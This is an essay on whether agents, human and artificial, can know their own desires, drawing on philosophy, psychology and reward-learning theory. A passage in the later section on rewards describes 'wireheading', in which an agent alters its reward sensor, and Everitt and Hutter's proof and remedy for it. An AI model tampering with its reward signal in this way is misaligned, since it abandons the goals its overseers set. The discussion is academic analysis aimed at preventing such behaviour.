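# Knowing what one wants: how far an agent can discover its own underlying goals

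## What it means to know what one wants, and how such knowledge is tested

Self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, believes or wants. Most philosophers think people can know their own mental states in a special way that they can't know other people's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). Psychologists have been less sure. Since at least the 1970s, they have checked what people say about themselves against other evidence, and researchers now run similar checks on AI language models. Wants are difficult for both philosophers and psychologists because it is often unclear what the right answer would be.

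Suppose Ruth, an engineer with two children, says she wants to work less, and means it. Yet she accepts every extra project her manager offers, and last spring, when no offer came, she asked for one. Nobody presses her, and she doesn't need the money. A friend who has watched this for three years concludes that Ruth doesn't really want to work less, but Ruth denies it. Both could be right, because "what Ruth wants" can mean at least four things.

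### Four senses of "what she wants"

The friend is talking about what drives Ruth's behaviour. A desire, in this sense, is a state that disposes an agent to bring about some outcome, whether or not the agent can report having it. This is close to the most widely held philosophical theory of desire, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Ruth may desire to be the person her colleagues cannot do without.

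She may feel drawn to something else. All week she keeps thinking of an empty Saturday by the river, and it looks good each time. For the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, this kind of insistent, favourable attention is enough for one sort of desire. But when the manager's email arrives, she may feel no pull at all and type "yes".

What she wants may also differ from what would satisfy her. She might get her Saturday by the river and be bored by eleven o'clock. People usually enjoy what attracts them, but not always. Addiction is the standard example. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains that attraction to a drug can stay extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure.

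Finally, Ruth may be telling her friend what she endorses on reflection. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) identifies a person's values with the ends she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good life. Harry Frankfurt (1971) had instead appealed to second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Watson objected that a second-order volition is only one more desire, and that a person might not care whether it prevails. On either account, Ruth can endorse a life with less work and still go on taking projects.

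Ruth can consciously want rest and have a hidden desire to be indispensable without being two people. Here "conscious mind" means the processes whose results she can report, such as felt pulls, inner speech and plans. "Motivational system" means the processes that give outcomes their value for her and drive her action, some of which she may be unable to report. The two overlap, because a plan she can state may also move her. Watson, who uses "motivational system" for whatever considerations move a person to act, denies that his contrast between motives and values splits people into two parts alien to each other. People value good meals, for example, only because they get hungry. Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and both desires are his. Frankfurt also allows that a person can want something while unaware of it, or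 while sincerely believing that he does not want it. So Ruth can want both the project and the free time, and be unaware of one of those desires.

### Knowing one fact about a desire and missing another

Even if Ruth comes to see that she wants her colleagues to need her, she may not know how strong the desire is. On the usual definition, the stronger of two desires is the one an agent would act on, other things being equal, if she believed that she could satisfy either but not both. Ruth may never have faced such a choice with other things equal. Her readiness to act also varies with sleep and mood, even when the desire itself doesn't seem to get stronger or weaker.

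She also doesn't need to know where the desire came from. Watson points out that the same wish to eat can come from hunger, a concern for nourishment, or the pleasure of eating. Ruth's wish to be needed might come from having a parent who praised only hard work, from last year's rumours of redundancies, or from both.

She may also be wrong about whether the desire caused a given act. She wants to be needed, but perhaps she took on a project in March because she was afraid of annoying her manager. In the best-known attack on self-report, published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have very poor access to the causes of their judgements and behaviour but can know their attitudes with "near certainty". The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts this distinction. A shopper who invents a reason for her choice ("I thought this one was better made") is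 wrong about the cause, and she also credits herself with a judgement she may never have made.

### Routes to an answer

Introspection is learning about one's own present or very recent mental states in a way that others cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions: the process must yield judgements about a mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on in it now or a moment ago. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be direct, take effort, or detect something that was there before one looked. By these conditions, Ruth can introspect the pull she feels towards Saturday, but not why she said yes in March, which she has to remember or reconstruct.

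Self-inference is working out one's own desires from one's behaviour, feelings or circumstances, much as an observer would. The encyclopedia's example is someone who decides that she must like Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it. Ruth could similarly infer a desire from the number of projects she has accepted. She could also use private evidence, such as a small rush of relief each time an offer comes in. She would then be introspecting the relief and inferring the desire from it. Theories differ on how much self-knowledge works this way and whether anyone ever introspects a desire itself.

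Privileged access is information about oneself that an equally informed observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel but others have to infer from your face, your words or a physiological reading. Philosophers often define the term slightly differently. *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* distinguishes "privileged" access, which means that one's beliefs about one's own mind are more likely to amount to knowledge than one's beliefs about other minds, from "peculiar" access, which means having a way of finding out that works only on oneself. A person can have peculiar access without much privileged access. Someone looking into a kaleidoscope, for example, has a view that nobody else in the room has, but she may be colour-blind without knowing it, and someone familiar with the design may know the pattern's symmetry better than she does.

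Confabulation is a sincere explanation of one's own conduct that is not based on the conduct's actual cause. The clearest cases come from Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients who had undergone surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. He showed the instruction "laugh" to one patient's right hemisphere alone, and the patient laughed. When asked why, the patient answered at once that the researchers came and tested him every month, and added, "What a way to make a living!" He answered sincerely, but his left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the instruction. An explanation produced this way could still be correct by luck, so one right answer from Ruth would not show that she had access to her reasons.

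### The problem of the criterion

We can show that Ruth is wrong about what she wants only if her statement conflicts with another measure that deserves more trust. That measure is the criterion, and every candidate for it has its own problems.

People sometimes seem wrong about what they want because their statement is compared with evidence about something else. Ruth's record of accepting projects contradicts her if she meant that she would turn down the next one given the choice, but not if she meant that she endorses a life with less work.

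A tendency to act is not always a desire, so choices are an imperfect test of what drives behaviour, even if they seem the natural one. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player whose belief that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault causes him to serve that way and double-fault, although he does not want to. Ruth's acceptances might likewise rest on a false belief that she would lose the job if she refused. Using behaviour to measure desire also risks circularity. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* warns that measuring wanting by how hard people will work for something confounds the motive with the behaviour it should explain. The alternative it describes is to ask people how much they want the thing, which again relies on self-report.

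Feelings and later satisfaction have the same weakness, since we ordinarily learn whether Ruth enjoyed her Saturday by asking her. Brain scans also depend on self-report, because they can identify pain only after researchers have matched scans with what people reported feeling. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this difficulty "the problem of calibration". Psychologists have also built indirect tests that infer attitudes from reaction times, but critics of the most prominent, the Implicit Association Test, object that its results vary between sittings and predict behaviour poorly. Endorsement is no more reliable, because which judgement counts as Ruth's own may depend on when she is asked. Watson notes that a strong desire can influence a person's judgement for as long as it lasts.

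Philosophers do not generally accept that any practical measure of attitudes overrides what people say about themselves. Better measures would not end the dispute, because it is partly about what an attitude is. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely assert one thing but are disposed to act as if they believed another. He argues that it is not quite right to say either that they have the professed belief or that they lack it. He is writing about belief, but the same may be true of a statement about desire, such as "Ruth wants to work less."

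An experimenter can sometimes test whether people know what they want by installing a preference, so that she knows the right answer in advance. She then has to show that the preference affects their behavior and that the findings also apply to desires acquired in the usual way. When she can't install a preference, a claim that someone is wrong about what they want is only as strong as the argument for the criterion used to judge it. The claim is much stronger when several criteria with different weaknesses all contradict what the person says.

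### Comparing the agent with an observer

Even a good criterion shows only whether Ruth's report is accurate, not how she arrived at it. To investigate how, researchers use an observer comparison, which tests whether an agent describes herself better than an outsider with the same evidence does.

Suppose Ruth's employer offers her fifty extra projects over some years. Before each one, she reads a description and rates how much she wants the project from 0 to 10. Researchers later record how many hours she spent on it. Her ratings correlate with the hours at 0.6, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so they account for 36 per cent (0.6 squared) of the variation in hours. A colleague who has the same descriptions and a record of Ruth's past choices also guesses how much she will want each project.

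If the colleague's guesses also correlate with her hours at 0.6, Ruth's reports are informative but give no sign of privileged access, because she could have produced them from evidence open to anyone. She may still have private information, since the two sets of ratings might be accurate for different projects. Combining them can test this. When two predictors each correlate with the outcome at *r*, and with each other at *ρ*, the best weighted mixture has a squared correlation of 2*r*²/(1 + *ρ*). The mixture's correlation is only about 0.62 if Ruth and the colleague agree closely (*ρ* = 0.9), but about 0.72 if they agree loosely (*ρ* = 0.4), in which case Ruth is adding something. Even then, she might be adding only a second opinion on the same descriptions, which could be tested by seeing whether a second colleague adds as much.

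In 1977 Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked people which facts about a job applicant had influenced their judgements of her. The answers were often wrong and closely matched the guesses of outsiders, as one would expect if both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about what influences people.

Now suppose that the colleague achieves a correlation of only 0.3. If the two really had the same evidence, Ruth has privileged access that the colleague lacks. But it is hard to ensure that they had the same evidence. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that people know themselves better mainly because they are always present to observe their own behaviour, and Ruth has been observing hers for forty years. Her rating might also have influenced what she did, if writing down a 9 made her feel bound to put in the hours. Fifty projects is also a small sample. With an observed correlation of 0.6,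 the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75.

Even a real advantage over the observer would not show introspection in a strong sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary for such introspection but not sufficient, because a report can depend on an inner state without the system representing that state as its own. For example, Ruth might imagine reading the offer, notice herself saying yes, and write down a 9. She would have used a resource that the colleague lacks without inspecting any desire.

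Language models offer an example of this comparison on a question simpler than desire. One group of researchers had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether this was self-knowledge by giving the prompt and the finished sentence to other models and asking them to judge the temperature too. The model that had written the sentence did no better than the others. Its answers followed the style of the text, which any reader could see, rather than the actual setting.

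## An agent that treats its rewards as evidence of its values

People often talk as though they had found out what they want. A woman says she thought she wanted to live in the country, then spent a year there and was bored. A man says he chased promotions for a decade and now thinks he was just doing what was expected of him. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agents, take such remarks almost literally. They argue that people hold beliefs about their own values, that these beliefs can be wrong, and that experience can correct them. If they are right, someone who cannot observe her desires directly could still build a fairly accurate self-model, a representation of her desires and tendencies that she uses to explain and predict her actions.

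Wentworth and Lorell use "values" to mean a structure in a person's mind that her statements, choices and moments of pleasure all reveal imperfectly. Watson used the word differently, to mean the ends a person would endorse in a cool moment.

### How a pleasant taste can be evidence

The argument starts from the difference between learning and learning about something. A dog that burns its nose on a stove learns to avoid stoves, but it may have no beliefs about what it wants. To learn about something, a creature needs a representation of that thing which it can correct. "I used to feel like going out, and now I don't" describes a change of urge, while "I thought I wanted to go out" describes a belief about a want. Wentworth and Lorell think the ease with which people say things like the second sentence is strong evidence that they have such beliefs. It is weaker evidence than they suggest,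 because people say just as easily that they used to care about their careers and no longer do, which describes a changed want, not a mistaken belief about one.

If people have beliefs about what they want, they need evidence for them, and it is not obvious what that evidence could be. Facts about how the world is do not settle how it ought to be, which philosophers call the is-ought gap. Two agents could agree on every fact about their surroundings and still pursue opposite ends. Reward raises a second puzzle. Here it means an internal signal that an experience or outcome is good, from which the agent learns. Reward seems to shape what people value, but it is not the same as what they value. A father who wants his daughter to be well wants something other than the glow he feels when she recovers.

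Wentworth and Lorell use each puzzle to solve the other. They propose that people learn about their values by using reward as evidence. If a meal felt good, for example, that is an ordinary fact about the person who ate it, and it is evidence about what she wants.

Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes that he values it. Then someone tells him he has been eating ant larvae. He pictures them squirming, feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how much he values the dish. Someone else tells him that escamoles are very healthy. He already believes that he values health, so he raises the estimate, this time without any new feeling. Later he reflects that he recoils from putting any insect in his mouth, so he would probably have felt disgusted whatever his values were, and he reverses part of the downgrade.

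Statisticians call this last step explaining away. A wet pavement suggests that it rained, but much less strongly once you learn that the sprinklers were on. Similarly, a built-in aversion to insects accounts for the man's disgust, so the disgust is weaker evidence about his values.

The man is using self-inference, partly from private evidence. If he wrote down his feelings honestly and gave a friend the notes, she could draw the same conclusions.

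Experiments on rats suggest that animals have to find out by experience what some outcomes are worth to them. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry likewise kept pressing at first when they were no longer hungry. The value guiding their actions changed only after they ate that food in their new state, and then they pressed less.

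Anthony Dickinson and Balleine suggested that this is how the system that plans actions learns what an outcome is really worth to the body. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* adds that this learning is incomplete. When an animal discovers that a new food is nourishing, the taste becomes only a little more pleasant, while a separate pull towards the food grows much more. So someone who judged her values by her pleasures alone could be relying on a signal that lags behind. The rat experiments also bear on only half of Wentworth and Lorell's argument, because an animal can learn from experience what to work for without having any beliefs about its own desires.

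### Company or status

Suppose Omar cannot tell whether he wants company or status, and gives each a probability of 0.5. He thinks a quiet evening with friends has a 0.8 probability of pleasing him if he wants company, and a 0.3 probability if he wants status. He then has three such evenings and enjoys them all.

He can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change his mind. Each pleasant evening multiplies the odds on company by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 2.67, then 7.1, then 19, so the probability that he wants company goes from 0.5 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. If a fourth evening weren't pleasant, it would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.7 and lower the probability to 0.84.

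Omar also goes to prize dinners, where his friends sit at his table while he collects an award. He is equally likely to enjoy these dinners whether he wants company or status, so each one multiplies the odds by 1. If he had started with the dinners and enjoyed a hundred of them, the probability that he wants company would still be 0.5, however happy they made him.

The figure of 0.95 depends heavily on what Omar assumed. If people who want status enjoy quiet evenings with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the same three evenings raise the figure only to 0.70. He probably gets these numbers from the common-sense psychology he shares with everyone around him, the kind that seems to have misled the people Nisbett and Bellows questioned. The calculation also treats the evenings as independent. If all three fell in a week when he was in love and everything pleased him, they should count for little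 more than one.

Omar might also be right that company pleases him and still accept every invitation to a prize dinner. His rewards are good evidence of what motivates him only to the extent that what pleases him matches what he wants.

### Rewards that deserve no trust

In their follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell consider a reward that a person has reason to distrust. If you are watching an unfamiliar object on television and half the screen turns blue, you conclude that the set is faulty rather than that half the object has become a blue square, because you know televisions fail this way. They think people should treat the rush from a drug similarly. Drugs are well known to interfere with reward, so the rush is poor evidence that a person's values have changed or that they have found something new to value.

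Omar's arithmetic gives the same result without any special rule for drugs. If a pill produces a rush 95 per cent of the time whatever he values, the rush leaves his odds unchanged, as the prize dinners do. But this works only if he knows he took the pill. If someone slipped it into his tea, he would attribute the rush to the people he was with.

An agent can know how to interpret its rewards and still seek out misleading ones. Computer scientists call it "wireheading" when an agent takes control of its own reward signal and stops pursuing what the signal was tracking. Wentworth and Lorell say that people can avoid wireheading by treating reward as evidence, but an earlier mathematical version of their idea, which they cite, shows that an agent needs more than that.

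*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that does not know its true utility function, the rule that gives each state of the world its value. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate rule. When it reaches a state and observes a reward, it discards every candidate that gives that state a value different from the reward, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. A chess-playing agent could learn which positions count as wins in this way.

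But suppose the agent can alter its sensor so that it always reads 1, the reward for winning. After observing a 1, the agent keeps only the rules under which its current position is worth 1, and concludes that it has won. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward-maximiser would, so it is just as willing to tamper with its sensor.

The proposed remedy is to limit which actions the agent may consider. The agent can predict a reward from what it knows about the world, including its sensor, or from its current beliefs about what is valuable. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. Once the sensor is broken, the agent's knowledge of the world predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. But if a game can be won, lost or neither, and the agent has no idea which positions are wins, its beliefs about value predict a 1 with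 a probability of only a third. Because the predictions disagree, the agent may not break the sensor. It can still learn from rewards it did not arrange.

Omar could apply the same test to the pill. He is almost certain that the pill would produce the glow, but his beliefs about his values give him no reason to expect it. However, the test works only if he already has reasonable expectations about what he values, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose the agent's starting beliefs.

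### Two subsystems in one agent

Wentworth and Lorell say little about where rewards come from. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its bearing on AI safety, explains this in detail in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026). The account is his own synthesis, and he does not present it as a consensus among neuroscientists.

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala. It starts out producing useless output and gradually builds a model of the world. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on genetically specified circuits. It triggers some reactions directly, such as goosebumps in the cold, and sends the Learning Subsystem the rewards that train it. Byrnes suggests, as a simplification, that a squirrel's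 brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn while the human brainstem rewards gaining social status, which is partly why similar learning systems come to do such different things.

The Steering Subsystem contains no concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce, because people learn those during their lives. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes an innate drive as a circuit that responds to things like hormonal signals and may not correspond to any familiar idea. A desire, by contrast, is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good. Omar's brainstem therefore doesn't contain an answer to his question. "Company" and "status" are concepts he learned, and several drives may have made each one seem good to him.

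Byrnes argues that neither the Learning Subsystem nor the Steering Subsystem could be an agent by itself. The Learning Subsystem cannot sustain a thought that the Steering Subsystem marks as bad, and the Steering Subsystem does not understand the world or make plans. He therefore rejects the view that the two are rivals, with a reasoning self in the cortex and primitive urges below, and compares them instead to two gears in one machine. A hunger striker may feel that her wish for freedom is her own and that her hunger intrudes on her, but on his account both come ultimately from innate drives. Without some drive behind it, her concern for freedom would be as hard to explain as a passion for some arbitrary activity.

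To explain why the hunger feels foreign to her, Byrnes suggests in a comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that an idea can seem good while the idea of oneself pursuing it seems bad. Eating seems good to the hunger striker, but being someone who gives in and eats seems bad, so she experiences hunger as an urge and not as something she wants. People say "I want it" when the idea of themselves pursuing it seems good. Elsewhere Byrnes adds that how people think about themselves is closely tied to how they think they look to others. If so, admiration can influence which desires a person claims as her own. Omar might sincerely report that he wants company because he likes the idea of being a man who wants it.

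Byrnes uses this to object to the drug example. Some people say that a drug gives them something they love, while others say that it has hijacked their reward system. Wentworth and Lorell would say that the second group has correctly identified bad evidence. Byrnes thinks the groups differ in whether the thought of themselves taking the drug seems good to them. Someone who finds it shameful will conclude that the drug's pull is an intrusion, whatever the quality of the evidence.

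Wentworth and Lorell reply that their model can accommodate this. If taking the drug and being a person who takes it produce different rewards, people will estimate a different value for each. That seems right, but people can't use the model to decide which of the two rewards to discount. A man ashamed of a harmless hobby can explain away his enjoyment of it as easily as an addict can explain away the rush from a drug.

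### When several goals fit the same rewards

Omar's question was easier than most because he considered only two answers. Suppose he now adds a third, that he wants rest, and gives each a probability of one third. If a quiet evening with friends also has a 0.8 probability of pleasing someone who wants rest, three pleasant evenings reduce the probability that he wants status to about 0.03. Company and rest end up at 0.49 each, and they would stay equal however many more pleasant evenings he had.

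To tell whether he values company or rest, he needs an experience that would reward him differently depending on which he values, such as a quiet evening alone. He may never have one, either because his friends are always around or because he is so sure he wants company that he never tries being alone. Separating company from status could be harder still, since people tend to win prizes in front of others. He can also test only the answers he has thought of. If he wants to be needed but has never considered that possibility, he will divide his confidence among the wrong answers.

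Readers of the original post raised a simpler objection. If you try something you expected to love and find it dull, you have learned about the thing, and your values may be unchanged. This is often true. The woman who was bored in the country may have wanted peace all along and been wrong about what the country was like. But this explanation fits the man who chased promotions less well, because he had won plenty of them and knew what they were like.

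Another reader asked how anyone could, in principle, tell a faulty reward from a genuine one. Two people might have the same history of rewards, yet one might call an episode an error while the other accepts it as part of what she values. The reply, which also appears in the discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares values to the temperature of a gas. A statistician who knew the speed of every particle would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature in her model, but the concept would remain useful. This comparison understates the difficulty, because more particles bring almost any reasonable starting beliefs about temperature into agreement, but more rewards never reconcile different starting beliefs about two goals that predict the same rewards.

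### When learning changes the answer

Omar's three evenings may also have changed what he was trying to measure. On Byrnes's account, a reward makes an idea seem good if that idea was active just before the reward. Omar might have wanted status at first and come to want company because the evenings went well. His estimate of 0.95 would then be right by the end, though it would have been wrong when he began.

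*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes a way to tell a change in a person's values from a change in her beliefs about them. Wentworth and Lorell define her values as whatever consistent pattern best summarises her rewards, and do not claim that a finished list of values sits somewhere in the brain. If no such pattern exists, they accept that a sceptic would be right to say she has no values to learn about. Her values have changed when two successive patterns summarise her rewards better than one, and they offer ageing and pregnancy as causes. Someone who thought she wanted power, but discovers that she can't bear to tread on others to get it, has changed only her beliefs if the thought of doing so would always have repelled her.

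The proposal is hard to apply because different accounts of an agent's values can both be short summaries of the same rewards. Suppose ten quiet evenings bored Omar and the next ten delighted him. He might have come to want quiet after the tenth, or he might have wanted it throughout and been too tired to enjoy the first ten. Rats present a similar choice. A strongly salty taste repels them until their bodies run short of salt, and then it attracts them. One commenter on the post preferred to say that the rats had valued a stable body all along. The proposal allows that description if it summarises the rewards best.

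People influence each other's rewards too. Another commenter described a child who grows up among hard-working peers and comes to feel good about doing his duty. If his parents had praised him for solving puzzles, he might have come to love insight instead. If he later "discovers" that he values hard work, he describes himself correctly, but the value came from his peers.

### Whether it pays to look

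Trying to find out what one wants takes time, and London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, work out when it is worthwhile. A well-known theorem in decision theory holds that, under broad conditions, a rational agent never expects to do worse by getting free information about the world. London and Mohseni prove a related result about refining one's values, which they model as dividing an option into more specific versions and evaluating each.

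Suppose Omar rates "Saturday with friends" at 6 out of 10. The option covers a dinner at home and a large party. He suspects that one would be worth 9 to him and the other 3, but hasn't yet thought about which. He can expect 6 if he picks blindly, but thinking first lets him choose the 9. The theorem requires that his current rating equal the average of the ratings he expects to reach after thinking, and that he believe the versions might differ in value. Then thinking first always has a positive expected gain, provided it takes no time or effort. If each round of thought takes the same time and effort but brings less than the one before, he should stop when the expected gain no longer makes up for them.

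Discovering one's underlying goals can help a lot when other people are involved. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. After reflecting, the two claimants realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have what matters most to them.

The theorem gives Omar a reason to reflect, but it doesn't guarantee that he will get his values right. The gain is measured by the ratings he will hold afterwards, so an hour's thought that left him confidently mistaken about parties would also count as a gain. London and Mohseni also limit their result to people spelling out commitments they already have, and set aside what philosophers call transformative experiences, which can change a person's preferences. Someone unsure whether she wants such an experience can't settle the matter just by trying it, because the experience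 may change the preferences she judges it by.

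## A mother who asks whether she wants another child

Having a child can be a transformative experience, so a woman who is unsure whether she wants a second child has to work it out before having one. Krista Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) describes a woman in this position.

Katherine is watching her son sleep in his crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her, and she can't tell whether they are an order, a question, or the answer to something she has been considering. She realises that she has been thinking on and off about a second child, and decides it is time to think about it properly.

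From then on she pays attention to what goes through her mind. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying "I think I want another" to herself to see whether she resists it, and she might well. All the while she feels that she either really wants another child or really doesn't, and that she needs to find out which.

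Philosophers disagree about how she could find out, and even about whether there is anything for her to find.

### Looking at the world instead of the mind

One group of accounts starts from Gareth Evans's observation about belief. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, just as you would if they asked whether there will be one, rather than searching your mind for a belief. If you conclude that there will be a war, you can add that you believe it. Philosophers call this method transparent because you look through the belief to whatever it is about.

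In *Knowing What I Want*, Alex Byrne turns the observation into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*, where *p* is any statement. The rule doesn't work for learning about other people, since the coin in your pocket is no reason to think that your colleague believes it is there. But it practically can't go wrong when you apply it to yourself, because you can't reason from *p* without believing *p*. You would be right that you believe the coin is in your pocket even if it weren't there.

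Desire needs a different question, because people want plenty of things that are not the case. Byrne first considers asking which option is best, and finds two problems. He might prefer an Indian restaurant to a sushi bar and still know that he would love to go to the sushi bar. And dinner with a tedious friend might be his best option, if the friend would otherwise refuse to publish his poetry, although he doesn't want to go at all. So he replaces "best" with "desirable", in the dictionary sense that covers whatever is pleasant, delectable or excellent. The rule becomes:

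If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ.

The letter φ (phi) stands for any action. Byrne holds that people typically learn what they want by trying to follow this rule. You can try to follow it if you merely believe that the option is desirable, but to actually follow it you must know that it is.

The rule can lead to false conclusions, but Byrne thinks it rarely does. People mostly want the options they consider desirable, whether or not they are right, so someone who follows the rule will usually form a true belief about what she wants. He calls the rule "practically self-verifying". He grants that a belief can be reliably true without being knowledge, and claims only that the burden of proof now lies with the doubters.

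If Byrne is right, people can learn what they want with the reasoning they use on everything else, and they need no special faculty for inspecting their minds. His account would also explain why the method works only on oneself. Walking three miles to work might be desirable for a colleague because it would spare her a traffic jam, but if she hasn't heard about the jam, she will want to drive.

An obvious worry is that you must already know what you want before you can call something desirable. Byrne replies that people rarely consider their own desires when weighing their options. When he decides whether to join a discussion in the department lounge, he wonders whether the others will applaud him or whether he will embarrass himself, not whether he wants to join in.

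To use Byrne's rule, Katherine would ask whether having a second child is a desirable option. Suppose she thinks it is, because her son would have company and she was happy when he was small. Under the rule, she should then conclude that she wants another child. But she could have believed this for months and still be standing by the crib, wondering whether she wants one. Lawlor makes a similar objection to Sydney Shoemaker, who held that a rational person who wants something will say yes to an offer of it, and can tell from this that she wants it. If someone could offer Katherine another child, she probably wouldn't know what to say. She would have to notice what the offer made her think and feel.

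### Judging something good without wanting it

In *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, Lauren Ashwell (2012) offers herself as a counterexample. She judges that having children in a supportive, loving home is valuable, yet she has no desire to have any, and she knows this. Conversely, she can be tempted by another glass of wine even when she is sure that drinking it would be a bad idea.

Byrne had anticipated cases of the first kind. He imagines lying miserably on a sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up. He doesn't want to go, and he doesn't conclude that he does. He explains this by adding an exception to the rule. You won't apply the rule if you believe that you intend to do something else, that you can't do both, and that the other thing is neither desirable nor better overall. Byrne intends to stay on the sofa, although he sees nothing good about it. He reasons that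 if he wanted to cycle, he would have got up.

This exception doesn't cover Ashwell's case, because she thinks that a life without children has many merits. By the rule, she should conclude that she wants children. Ashwell also argues that Byrne has the order backwards. If staying on the sofa has no merits, a person's only reason for deciding to stay is that she doesn't want to get up. She must know this before she decides, so she can't learn it from her decision.

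Michael Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends the rule and reports Byrne's later reply that cycling may strike you as having real attractions, but a single drawback, such as being tiring, may outweigh them. Roche adds that the judgement should be about the option all things considered. If we extend this reply to Ashwell's case, the mother finds parenthood good in many respects but not desirable on balance.

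Roche uses the example of Sinclair, a smoker, to discuss people who want what they judge to be bad. Sinclair has decided that he urgently needs to quit, but he keeps checking his watch before his break and can't stop picturing a cigarette. Roche suggests that he may have an urge rather than a desire, or that he may have a desire but discover it by another method, inferring it from these mental images and his impatience for the break.

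The first reply could protect the rule from any counterexample. If whatever stops Ashwell from wanting children also counts against their being desirable for her, then what she judges desirable can never differ from what she wants, and she may need to know what she wants before she can judge. The second reply concedes that people sometimes use another method, and they seem to need it most in difficult cases.

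It is also unclear how closely people's desires match their judgements. Roche admits that Byrne does little more than assert the match, and supports it himself with everyday examples, such as a father who wants his children to be healthy and thinks their health desirable. Neither philosopher measures it. Even a close match might not help Katherine. Suppose a person's judgements match her desires on 95 of 100 options, but she asks herself what she wants only about the ten hardest. If all five mismatches are among those ten, the rule will be right only half the time when she needs it.

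Ashwell herself proposes that people attend to what looks good to them, which can differ from what they judge to be good. In a famous illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even after you have measured them. Similarly, wine can still look attractive to someone who has decided that it isn't worth having. A dentist can convince a patient that flossing is valuable without making it appealing, and an old hobby can stop appealing to someone who still believes in it. Katherine would picture a second child and notice whether the prospect attracted her, whatever she thought of its merits.

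This handles the counterexamples better, but it assumes more. Ashwell accepts that people would need some capacity to see value in things, or to seem to see it, and that their desires would probably have to cause these appearances. The method would then depend on more than ordinary reasoning and lose some of the economy that was a main reason for adopting it.

Ashwell's conference paper *Knowing Our Desires* raised two further difficulties. People can like something without being motivated to get it, so how good it looks may reflect the liking rather than a desire. Katherine could delight in thinking about newborns without wanting to raise another. The second difficulty comes from research on young children. If desirability seemed to be a property of the object itself, children should assume that everybody wants what they want. But at around two and a half they recognise that people want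 different things, before they show a similar grasp of differences in belief. Ashwell concluded that a person who wants to know her desires has to attend partly to herself.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's account in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) casts doubt on the idea that Katherine is looking for a desire she already has. He argues that a rational person who asks whether she wants something can ordinarily answer by deciding whether it is worth wanting. Her deliberation forms or re-forms the desire, and she knows what she wants because she has just made up her mind. Katherine by the crib would then be undecided, rather than unaware of a desire she already had.

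Moran allows that people can learn about their desires in other ways, such as by believing a therapist. But he thinks that a person who can't endorse what she learns is estranged from it, so the information "may as well be about some other person". Eric Marcus illustrates the problem with an example in *Knowing what you Want*. Issa is hungry and asks her roommate Rudy what she wants to eat. He says ice cream, because whenever she asks that question, she is happy if she has ice cream and regrets anything else. Issa has good evidence that Rudy is right. Yet Marcus thinks that if she goes to the freezer for this reason, she is following advice and not acting on her own desire. The thought of ice cream may not move her at all, and she may need willpower to eat it. Katherine's husband could likewise convince her that she wants another baby without making her any more inclined to have one.

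However, some desires that a person doesn't know through deliberation still feel like her own. Ashwell sometimes wants to watch another episode of a generic crime drama when she should be working. She doesn't know this by judging the programme worthwhile, but she feels guilty about the desire, so she evidently regards it as hers. Moran himself accepts that someone can want a thing because it is disgusting and still acknowledge the desire as her own.

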